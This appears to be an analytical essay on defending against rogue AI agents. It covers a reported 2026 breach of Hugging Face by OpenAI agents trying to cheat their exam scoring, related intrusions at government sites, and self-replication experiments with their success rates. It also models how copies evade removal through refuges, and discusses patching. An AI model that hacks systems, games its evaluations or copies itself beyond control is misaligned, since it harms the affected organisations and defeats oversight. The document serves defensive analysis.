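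People drew different lessons from the refusals. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", and argued that open models give everyone access to defensive tools. Hugging Face is built around open models, so it has an interest in this argument. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

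Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure. It said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and recommended that defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident. SANS ISC, a group that monitors internet threats, similarly advised companies in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* to try their tools on real attack material in advance.

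A hosted model that analysed attack code for anybody would also do it for attackers who claimed to be investigators. Developers therefore need some way to tell defenders from attackers, such as checking defenders before an emergency. Running a model locally avoids the problem, but it takes suitable computers and people who know how to use them. Hugging Face, an AI company, could switch models during an emergency, but a hospital or a school district might not be able to. The fallback also depended on government policy. The same month, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

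### More than 100 notices

Hugging Face was one of many targets. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found (IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026)). Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported that their AI had gone rogue and hacked other organisations, according to Chee's *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* (2026).

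OpenAI told the organisations that its agents *may* have accessed their systems, so the notices don't amount to 100 break-ins. Sabin (2026) points out in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that in many of the newly reported cases the agents were using databases and websites that were already public.

Researchers from the AI lab Transluce, the security company Corridor and other institutions used web archives to study some of this activity. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, apparently trying to answer a benchmark question about school counsellors and race-related bullying. One request was a crude, failed attempt to get past the site's normal filters. The department saw no effect on its services.

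The researchers also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, 13 of which carried attacks. Those attacks apparently failed too, and the researchers don't confidently attribute them to OpenAI. They found no case in these datasets of an agent obtaining information that wasn't already public.

Jack Cable, a co-founder of Corridor who co-wrote the report, told Sabin that the hacks of the government websites were "quite limited, quite rudimentary", and that AI models mostly exploit kinds of flaw that defenders have known about for decades. He was not describing the Hugging Face attack as rudimentary. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called that attack "very sophisticated" after reading the technical timeline. SANS ISC, working from the two companies' first statements, considered its techniques mundane and only the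 autonomy new. Willison's and SANS ISC's judgements are compatible if the agents joined many familiar steps into a long chain without human help.

In Australia, an agent did get into systems behind the Medicare statistics portal, a public website with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence". ABC News dates the intrusion to 18 July, whereas Chee dates it to June. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. The prime minister called the delay unacceptable. Australia's own security agencies hadn't noticed the intrusion.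 The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own testing from 25 to 28 July. Across 122 evaluation attempts, its staff found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agents targeted real people and organisations without success (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*).

### Entry, detection and response

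None of these sources sorts the incidents by how the defences combined, so what follows is a judgement from the facts of each case.

Within one company, keeping agents out is a weakest-link problem. Hugging Face had to secure every way in because the agents needed only one. Agents that quickly try every entrance soon find the least secure one. An executive at the security firm Zscaler, quoted by Chee, compared the change to going from checking your locks once a year to having someone try every window, gate and side door within minutes.

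It's less clear that entry is weakest-link *across* companies. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their exam was automatically scored, so that they could cheat (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A poorly guarded company without that information would have been no use to them. The agent in Australia was also after specific information, the figures held by the Medicare portal. When an agent needs something that only one organisation has, that organisation's protection depends mostly on its own defences, as with Brooks's inner dyke.

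But the agents also needed somewhere to work from. Early on 9 July they were running commands on an outside machine (Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*), which skybrian identifies as an unsecured environment on the cloud service Modal. Almost any computer might have done, so preventing entry at this step was a weakest-link problem across the whole internet.

Detection seems to be a best-shot problem, because one alarm from Hugging Face, OpenAI or an outsider might have been enough. OpenAI was in the best position to raise it, with the strongest models and access to the agents' records. Yet Forlini reports that it didn't learn of the breach until a week later. Qasim Mithani of the security company depthfirst told Chee that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't active during the incident, and that it could have flagged the behaviour more than a day before the breach. Under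 the best-shot rule, detection depends on the best effort that somebody actually makes, so even the most capable defender adds nothing if it isn't monitoring.

One successful detection also didn't protect everyone. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines, but it didn't know where they came from and couldn't shut them down at the source. Other OpenAI agents, which had played no part in the attack, then used keys left behind by the first group to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. According to 80,000 Hours, this finally set off OpenAI's alarm on 19 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A best-shot search requires that finding the agents be enough to remove them, and in this case it wasn't.

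OpenAI's later review fits the best-shot rule better, because by searching its own records, one company could identify activity at more than 100 organisations, including an intrusion that a national government had missed. But the review came too late to prevent any of it. Volunteers were also searching, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how they kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. Their efforts were partly cumulative, because each find revealed more of the activity.

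Much of the response is private protection. When Hugging Face rebuilt its machines and replaced its keys, it protected itself and the people who rely on it, but not the Australian government. Analysis is easier to share, because one good model can read many organisations' logs. A lead in frontier models could therefore help a great deal, if defenders had access to those models. Defenders also need information. Australian officials weren't confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after the email.

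### From one breach to a catastrophe

Whether the defence failed in 2026 depends on the harm it was meant to prevent. Rogue agents got into at least one organisation, but they did not cause a catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe was not a strict weakest-link problem, because the failure of one target did not bring down the rest.

The damage may have been small because the remaining safeguards held, or because the agents had no reason to do more. The agents at Hugging Face were focused on an exam, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that they tried to alter the public models and failed. The limited damage is therefore only weak evidence that the defences were strong. 80,000 Hours warns that future harms could be far more serious, and that the swarm could have chosen a target with weaker security.

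However, breaking in is only the first step in most routes to a large disaster. Chee reports that the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten frontier models on simulated systems. All ten gained initial access, but only six completed every objective in at least two runs, and the models were less reliable at later steps. A system that is easy to break into therefore doesn't make the rest of the attack easy. Many break-ins also lead to nothing dangerous, since access to a statistics portal, for example, gives an agent no obvious way to shut down a power grid.

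Breaches at shared suppliers are the ones that could spread. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a single faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. That was an accident, but it shows how widely one supplier's failure can affect others. Hugging Face is also a supplier, because other organisations run the models and software they download from it. Its finding that the published software was clean may therefore be the most reassuring part of the disclosure. If the agents had altered a popular model, many organisations could have been affected instead of one.

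Many small breaches might also cause serious damage together. Ortutay reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and that a network of hijacked machines could do billions of dollars in damage. In the incidents up to October, agents reached many organisations without anyone directing them to attack, but this doesn't establish Amodei's claims.

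### When the strongest models go rogue

The case for relying on a frontier lead depends on rogue agents being weaker than the best AI under human direction. That wasn't true at Hugging Face, where the main model behind the attack was an unreleased OpenAI model that no outside defender could have used.

In the earlier notation, $a$ was about equal to $H$, so the lead was about zero. The condition for keeping an agent out of every target then becomes

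$$d_{\min} \ge H.$$

The worst-guarded target would have to withstand the strongest AI in existence. Hugging Face was in an even worse position, because its margin during the log analysis, $b_i - a$, was probably negative.

This could easily happen again. Developers test their strongest models before release, sometimes with refusals reduced, so a rogue agent can have new abilities before outside defenders have anything to match them. Sabin cites a report that AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models had exceeded the limits of their pre-deployment tests.

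Defenders have advantages other than stronger AI. OpenAI had the same models as its rogue agents and controlled the computers they ran on, so it could have switched them off once it noticed. Ordinary maintenance also helps. Sabin lists closing exposed services, replacing leaked keys, repairing known flaws and limiting access, none of which needs a frontier model. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and expelled the remaining agents without a model as strong as theirs, but most of the 700 agents had already stopped by then, so we don't know whether it could have expelled them all.

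## Finding and removing AI agents that copy themselves

Detection is closer to a pure best-shot task than any other part of the defence against rogue agents. If one hunter finds an agent and publishes a description of it, thousands of organisations can check their own machines for it, including many that would never have spotted it themselves. A frontier lead therefore helps everyone, because only the best hunter has to be good enough to find the agent. Removal is harder if the agent has copied itself, because the hunters have to find every copy.

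### What the best hunter needs

One hunter's skill protects everybody only if the hunter can see the computers the agent is using, has the authority to act on them (or can reach someone who does), and shares what it finds.

A self-copying agent does leave traces. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, list large file transfers, unusual activity on AI chips and scanning of the network. A cloud company can look for these across its own data centres, but probably nobody is looking for them on a television box in someone's living room. Let $V_i$ be the set of computers that hunter $i$ can observe, and $h_i$ the hunter's skill. An agent on computer $j$ then faces a search of strength

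$$D_j = \max_{i:\ j \in V_i} h_i.$$

If no hunter can observe computer $j$, then $D_j$ is zero, however good the best hunter is. An agent that can choose where to run will do best where $D_j$ is lowest. So the search is best-shot on any one computer but can be weakest-link across computers.

In July 2026, Hugging Face could expel OpenAI's agents from its own machines but didn't have the authority to stop them at their source. A researcher who finds a copy on a foreign company's server may have no legal way to switch it off, and the company may not answer emails.

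Companies may be reluctant to share descriptions of an intruder, since reporting one also reveals their own breach. Sharing is also less useful when the copies differ. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the copies were set up differently, so a precise description of one might not match the next. Better AI could help write a description that covers more of them, but it wouldn't give the hunter access or legal authority.

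### How well AI agents can copy themselves

To copy itself, an agent has to move its *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its supporting software to another computer and run them there. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides this task into four abilities: getting hold of the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and staying there without people regaining control.

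UK AISI tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. On 15 of them, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But every model failed to get past an identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting copies. An agent needs all four abilities to spread without help, so the weakest-link rule applies to the agent here, and its weakest ability limits it. UK AISI tested the steps separately and did not claim that a model able to do each one could do them all in sequence.

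Air and colleagues, who work at or with the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in an experiment published in May 2026. They instructed an agent to break into a second machine and install a working AI model there, with the software to run it as an agent. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered queries.

| Model carrying out the attack | Working copies | Success rate |
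|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs.

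The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of copying themselves, because their developers keep their weights private. To copy itself, a rogue Claude would first have to steal its own weights. The Qwen models, by contrast, copied themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

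Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes a sceptical security specialist, Jamieson O'Reilly. O'Reilly pointed out that the researchers had deliberately put flaws in the target machines, and compared such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought even a medium level of monitoring could make the results look much less frightening.

The researchers acknowledge most of this. They gave each target one easy flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and they told the agent where to find the flaw. But the objection applies more to the break-in than to the copying. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36, so the rise from 6% to 81% came entirely from what they did after breaking in. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often these agents could get into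 a well-defended company, but better evidence that they have become much more capable of installing a copy once they are in.

O'Reilly also argued that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. This is a serious obstacle for the larger Qwen model, which takes up about 119 gigabytes, but smaller models are easier to move. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on running and spreading small models on cheap hardware. One model with nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of device.

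They also had GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in July, spread a model with eight billion parameters across an isolated network. It spread the model to all eight machines in four of five runs and to seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the study. The researchers had removed some security measures and did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer still made mistakes when they tried to combine all the steps. Zhou and Freeman expect such models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

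Running on stolen computers also removes a simple way to stop an agent. A company that hosts the model an agent relies on can cut the agent off. If several companies host models that are good enough, the agent can switch between them, so all of them have to refuse it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that runs open-weight models on the machines it takes over, so the companies' refusals and usage limits have no effect on it.

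All of these agents were following researchers' instructions, so none of them was rogue. The experiments measure whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would do so uninstructed. Air and colleagues note that the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a suitable group of machines.

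### Finding one copy and finding all of them

Copying makes an agent easier to discover and harder to eliminate. Take 500 copies, and let each have only a 1% chance of being noticed, independently of the others. The chance that hunters notice at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

Now let the hunters be so good that they find each copy with probability 0.99. The chance that they find all 500 is

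$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007.$$

On average they miss five copies. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would have to miss no more than about one copy in 10,000. So even mediocre hunters can easily discover that an agent is loose, but removing every copy in a single sweep may be too hard for excellent ones.

The calculation assumes that finding one copy doesn't help hunters find the others. If all the copies shared a trace that exposed them, the hunters' chance of finding them all would be 0.99 instead of 0.007. Copies that keep in touch may also lead hunters from one to the next. A careful agent could avoid this by dividing its copies into small groups that use different methods and never communicate with each other, but the groups would then find it harder to work together.

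Hunters can also search more than once. If the five missed copies stayed inactive, a second independent sweep of the same quality would usually catch them, and the chance of having found all 500 would rise to about 0.95. But the missed copies can make new ones between sweeps.

### A race between copying and removal

A better model treats the hunt as a race. Let each copy make new copies at a rate $k$ per day, and let the hunters remove copies at a rate $r$ per day. If there are $N_0$ copies at the start, the expected number after $t$ days is

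$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{(k-r)t}.$$

The hunters need to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to find every copy in one sweep. If copying adds 10% a day and the hunters remove 12% a day, it takes about 460 days to reduce 10,000 copies to about one. If the hunters double their removal rate to 24%, it takes about 66 days. If they remove only 8% a day, the number of copies doubles every 35 days.

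After 460 days the expected number of copies is one, but if copying and removal happen at random at these rates, there is about an 85% chance that none are left. That chance reaches 99% after about 600 days. The hunters would have to keep up their effort for months after the problem had apparently gone away, which might be hard to justify to whoever was paying.

A frontier lead can raise $r$, since better AI might recognise copies sooner and handle thousands of cases at once. But more capable rogue agents also copy themselves faster. Suppose each copy finds one promising machine every two days. With the 19% success rate of the larger Qwen model, $k$ is about 10% a day. With the 81% rate of Claude Opus 4.6, it is about 40%, and a removal rate of 24% is no longer enough. So the lead has to be large enough for defenders to remove copies faster than rogue agents make them, and a lead in general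 capability may not help.

If copies are made and removed at constant rates, their number falls when removing half of them takes less time than they would take to double without removals. Zhou and Freeman estimate that copies on household devices would double within days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If copies would double every five days without removals, and removing half of them took ten days, their number would still double every ten days.

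The ten-day figure is for ordinary intrusions, though, and hunters who know what they are looking for could be much faster. The copying might also be slower than the tests suggest. In experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, but the agent already had its next target. They think the likely bottleneck is finding suitable machines on the open internet.

### Refuges

The race has so far had a single removal rate, but hunters won't be equally effective everywhere. If $k_j$ and $r_j$ are the rates in place $j$, the hunters eliminate the agents only if

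$$\min_j\,(r_j - k_j) > 0.$$

The weakest-link rule applies here too. Suppose 9,900 copies are in places where hunters remove 12% a day, and 100 are in places where they remove 5%. Copying adds 10% a day in both. After 100 days, the 9,900 have shrunk to about 1,300, while the 100 have grown to about 14,800. The poorly searched places now hold over 90% of the copies, up from 1% at the start.

A *refuge* is a place where rogue agents can run and that no hunter can search or shut down. Possible refuges include a data centre whose government refuses to cooperate with foreign investigators, a company that deliberately shelters the agents, and a large collection of household devices that nobody inspects. If even one refuge exists, hunters can't reduce the number of copies to zero, even if they remove every copy elsewhere.

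Even so, good hunters can limit what comes out of it. Suppose a full refuge sends out $m$ new copies a day, and the copies outside face the usual race. If $r$ is greater than $k$, the number outside settles at

$$N^* = \frac{m}{r-k}.$$

If the refuge sends out ten copies a day, and the copies outside it grow by 10% a day while defenders remove 12% a day, the number outside settles at about 500. Doubling the removal rate to 24% cuts this to about 71. Removing agents faster than they copy themselves therefore still helps, but defenders can never stop, and the agents can spread again if removal slows.

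Another option may be to cut the refuge off from the network. Its agents then can't attack anybody online, and $m$ falls to zero for copies that spread through the network. This is like Brooks's inner dyke, which protects one landowner from a neglectful neighbour. Cutting off one hosting company is more practical than cutting off a country, or millions of devices that share connections with their owners' phones and laptops.

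### Conficker and Emotet

Defenders have faced a similar problem with *botnets*, which are networks of infected computers that somebody controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Two large operations against them had quite different results.

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected machine looked for instructions at a list of internet addresses that changed every day. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the bodies that manage internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked those addresses before the worm's creators could use them.

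Early versions of the worm generated 250 addresses a day, but a version from March 2009 generated 50,000, spread over more than 100 domains such as those of individual countries. The creators needed only one working address to send new instructions, so the group depended on every domain registry to block the addresses in its domain. The later version could also pass instructions directly between infected machines, which blocking addresses could not prevent.

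The group largely took control of the Conficker botnet away from its creators, who eventually abandoned it, but the computers' owners still had to remove the worm themselves. Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw a month before the worm appeared, yet nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group began its work. If the number fell from five million to one million in that time, the net decline averaged less than 0.1% a day. Better detection would hardly have changed this, because defenders could already see which addresses the infected machines were connecting from but had very little power to act on those machines.

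The police did have that power with Emotet. It began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details, and its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, seized its control servers. They then used the botnet's own channel to send the infected machines an update that deleted Emotet in April.

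This looked like complete removal for a few months, until another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet in November 2021 on machines TrickBot already controlled. The police had emptied one network, but Emotet's creators or their associates still had the software and another way to distribute it.

Self-copying AI agents could be harder to remove than either botnet. Taking over Conficker's addresses and Emotet's servers worked because the infected machines waited for outside instructions, but an AI agent that carries its own model can decide what to do on its own. Zhou and Freeman warn that such an agent would have no central point for defenders to shut off. Defenders also have no obvious equivalent of the update that deleted Emotet if an agent accepts no outside updates.

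The comparison is limited because AI agents need much more storage and computing power than an ordinary worm. Conficker could sit on an old office computer for years without anyone noticing. An owner is more likely to notice a model that keeps the processor running at full power, and may unplug the computer.

### Could hunters remove every copy?

People disagree about whether rogue agents of roughly human ability could be shut down completely. Landymore reports that Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research and a co-author of its experiment, thinks it may soon be impossible because a rogue AI could copy itself onto thousands of computers.

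This view could hold even if the agents aren't superhuman. Powerful chips are already scattered around the world, including in gaming computers, and few governments know where they all are. An agent with money could rent chips from sellers who do little to check their customers, or pay people to buy chips and set up companies in their own names. Its copies could then run in dozens of separate groups, each with its own security. Insurgencies and criminal hacking networks organized in similar ways have survived long campaigns against them. The agent might need only one uncooperative country as a base.

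The opposing case is that chips are scarce and hard to hide. The more work the agents do, the more chips they need and the easier they are to find. The most capable models need expensive equipment, most of which sits in data centres with known owners. Those owners could check their customers, and payment companies could stop suspicious purchases. Some sceptics also doubt the warnings. An expert quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's account.

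Scarcity can be added to the race. If only $K$ machines are suitable for the agents, copying slows as they fill up:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = kN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right) - rN.$$

If the copying rate $k$ is greater than the removal rate $r$, the number of copies settles at $K(1 - r/k)$, where $K$ is the number of suitable machines. With 100,000 suitable machines, a copying rate of 10% and a removal rate of 8%, that is 20,000 copies. If half of those machines disappear, an agent that searches at random finds suitable machines half as often. Its copying rate falls to 5%, which is below the removal rate, so the copies die out. A shortage of chips can therefore determine whether the agents survive, because it limits how fast they spread as well as how many there can be.

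This argument is stronger for large models than for small ones. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable AI chips, but cheap household devices are plentiful. Zhou and Freeman connected 15 television boxes, at $55 each, to run a model with 26 billion parameters. The boxes produced about one token, or word fragment, every 2.5 seconds.

华尔街见闻 also reports a calculation about the Kimwolf botnet, which had more than two million devices at its peak. Those devices could run about 133,000 copies of such a model, but their combined output would only match that of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip. The largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands of comparable chips. Even a very large number of agents would be very slow if confined to devices like these, and it's hard to see how they could compete with human-directed AI in research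 or any contest that rewards speed.

Both sides may be partly right. Hunters could shut rogue agents out of most of the world's computing power and still fail to remove them all, leaving some to survive at a scale too small to challenge the leading AI systems. A lead in frontier AI and control over chips help to keep them at that scale, but complete removal depends on the place that is searched least well.

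Keeping the number of copies low may be enough against spam or attacks that flood websites with traffic. It is less reassuring if one surviving copy could do serious harm by itself, or if a hidden group could grow into something much more capable. The danger could also grow even if the amount of hardware stays the same. If small models keep improving, the same television boxes will be able to run more capable agents, although hunters may have better models by then too.

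## Finding flaws in software and cryptography, and repairing them everywhere

A self-copying agent needs ways into new machines, and software flaws provide many of them. To fix a flaw, somebody has to find it and write a repair, and then everyone who uses the software has to install the repair. Finding a flaw is a best-shot task, because one good researcher or one strong AI system can find it for everybody. Installing the repair is a weakest-link task, at least if the aim is to keep a rogue agent from getting in anywhere. A frontier lead can therefore help a great deal with finding flaws but much less with getting repairs onto every machine.

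### How a repair reaches its users

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the usual process for repairing a software flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw privately tells the software's maker. The maker confirms it, writes and tests a fix (a *patch*), and releases the patch with a public notice listing the affected versions. Each organisation that uses the software then has to check whether it is affected, test the new version alongside its other systems, and install it.

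Until a patch is released, a few people do the work for everyone, and strong AI already helps them. Google used AI to find a flaw in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before the code was released. When a flaw is caught this early, finding it is almost all of the work, because users have no patch to install.

Most of the software that rogue agents could attack is already in use, though. Its makers usually write patches fast enough. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, says that makers fixed 96.9% of the issues it found within its 90-day deadline or an extension. Murphy and Stone conclude that most systems don't remain insecure because fixes are written too slowly. An AI that wrote each fix in an hour would give owners more time to install it, but they would still have to do so.

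Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. This helps anyone whose machines update themselves, but it also creates a record amount of work for an organisation that tests and installs patches by hand. If its staff can handle 20 patches a week and 30 arrive, the backlog grows by about 500 a year, and each patch in it comes with a public notice of the flaw it fixes.

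### The head start

A *head start* is the time between defenders finding a weakness and rogue agents being able to use it. Write $h$ for the head start and $r_j$ for the time from the discovery until machine $j$ has the repair. The machine is exposed if

$$r_j > h.$$

Suppose the head start is 90 days and a flaw affects a million machines. If 10% of them take longer than 90 days to get the repair, 100,000 are still exposed when the head start ends, and an agent that needs only one machine can attack any of them. How early the other 900,000 were repaired within the 90 days doesn't change this.

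The benefit of a longer head start depends on the slowest owners. If they repair the same fraction of the remaining machines every day, the 100,000 exposed after 90 days fall to 10,000 after 180 and to about one after 540. But if 1% of the machines never get the repair, 10,000 stay exposed however long the head start is.

Some machines never get the fix. Murphy and Stone recall Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to secure their connections. People who ran affected web servers and browsers could upgrade quickly. But makers of firewalls and industrial control systems had built those web servers into their own products, and their customers had to wait for each maker to rebuild and test its products. That took weeks, or never happened if the maker had gone out of business.

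The length of the head start depends partly on how far the strongest models are ahead of the rest. If only the strongest models can find a flaw, agents running on weaker ones can't find it until those models catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind frontier models in its internal evaluations. It has since measured narrower gaps, but it cautions that those results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in frontier models' hacking ability.

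A patch can end the head start much sooner, because it shows attackers what was wrong. Murphy and Stone mention a researcher who had GPT-4 analyse the patches for a hole in a remote-login library and write a working attack. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the public record of code changes to turn several serious published flaws into attacks within hours. Both models were far weaker than those of late 2026. So an agent that couldn't find a flaw itself can still exploit it if it understands the patch.

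Counting all times from the day defenders find the flaw, we can write

$$h = \min(t_{\text{find}},\ t_{\text{patch}} + t_{\text{read}}),$$

where $t_{\text{find}}$ is how long rogue agents need to find the flaw by themselves, $t_{\text{patch}}$ is how long the maker takes to publish the patch, and $t_{\text{read}}$ is how long the agents then need to turn it into an attack. Say that a frontier lead keeps $t_{\text{find}}$ at 200 days, the maker publishes after 60, and the agents need one day to read the patch. The head start is 61 days, and the owners get one of them. A bigger lead in finding flaws would raise the 200 and leave the owners with the same single day.

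A patch can also reveal similar flaws to attackers. Microsoft patched a weakness in SharePoint, its file-sharing product, that nobody was thought to be exploiting. Within days, Chinese state hackers were attacking through a similar weakness that had no patch.

Defenders have also wasted head starts. The US National Security Agency knew for years about a flaw in Windows called EternalBlue and told Microsoft only after hackers had leaked it. Its discovery protected nobody else in the meantime, because a best-shot defence works only if the best finder shares what it finds. Microsoft then released a patch about two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017. Patched machines were immune, but the attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

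### When more searching helps the attacker

A real system has many flaws, and an attacker can use any that the defenders have missed. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to Murphy and Stone's summary, extra investment tends to favour attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simple model shows why. Let a system have $n$ flaws. The defenders find and fix each one with probability $p$, and the attackers find each one with probability $q$, independently. The expected number of flaws that the attackers can use is

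$$U = nq(1-p).$$

The table gives $U$ for a system with 100 flaws. In the middle column, the two sides search equally hard, so $p = q$. In the last column, the defenders get two independent chances to find each flaw for every one the attackers get, so the defenders miss it with probability $(1-q)^2$.

| Attackers' chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws, equal search | Usable flaws, defenders search twice |
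|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attackers more to use. Once both find nearly all of them, the defenders have already fixed most of what the attackers find. The defenders' extra effort removes only about one usable flaw in ten at the top of the table, but a much larger share further down. A frontier lead in finding flaws may therefore be most valuable once AI has become very good at it. Even then, the search has to be nearly complete, because when both sides find 99% of the flaws, there is still only a 37% chance that the attackers have none they can use.

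The result depends on the system being fixed and having a finite number of flaws. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing, as suppliers alter their code and new features arrive, and that repairs can introduce flaws. An AI that wrote a lot of new code could keep a system near the top of the table even while other AIs searched it thoroughly.

It also depends on how defenders behave, and this is Murphy and Stone's main objection. The argument assumes that defenders notice the growing risk and invest against it in time. Suppose instead that an owner installs only a fraction $u$ of the repairs that defenders have produced. Then

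$$U = nq(1-up).$$

If $u$ is one half and the two sides search equally hard, $U$ rises all the way from zero to $n/2$ as the searching improves. This owner never reaches the stage at which more investment favours the defence. With 100 flaws and perfect searchers on both sides, the attackers have 50 ways in, while an owner who installs everything has none to worry about. (The formula is generous to the slow owner, since attackers can also learn about flaws from the patches.)

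### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone define a *trailing-edge organisation* as one with old software, few security staff and slow repairs. They cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Two in five used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year.

The 32% measures policies, so we can't infer from it how many machines go unpatched. A small business with no policy may own only laptops that update automatically, and a large one with a strict policy may still leave a server unpatched.

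In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted the credit-reporting company Equifax, whose staff started patching immediately and thought they had finished within days, but they had missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to spot them. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax hadn't acted on it in time.

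Most trailing-edge organisations have got away with weak security so far. Murphy and Stone think this is because attacks needed skilled people, who were scarce and went after targets that were likely to pay. In its simplest form, an attack is worth making if

$$\pi g > c,$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of success, $g$ is the gain and $c$ is the cost. If a small firm would yield \$2,000 and an attack has a one-in-ten chance of working, the expected gain is \$200. A criminal who has to spend \$5,000 worth of time will leave the firm alone, but one who can send an AI agent for \$50 won't. The firm's security hasn't changed, but it has become a target.

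Murphy and Stone were writing about people who use AI, and a rogue agent might weigh an attack differently. It might want computers more than money, which would make a company with good servers attractive even if it held little interest for human criminals. The threat of prison, which Murphy and Stone count among the deterrents for human attackers, wouldn't apply to it. But an agent trying to stay hidden risks more with each failed attempt than a criminal in a safe country does, so it may choose its targets more carefully.

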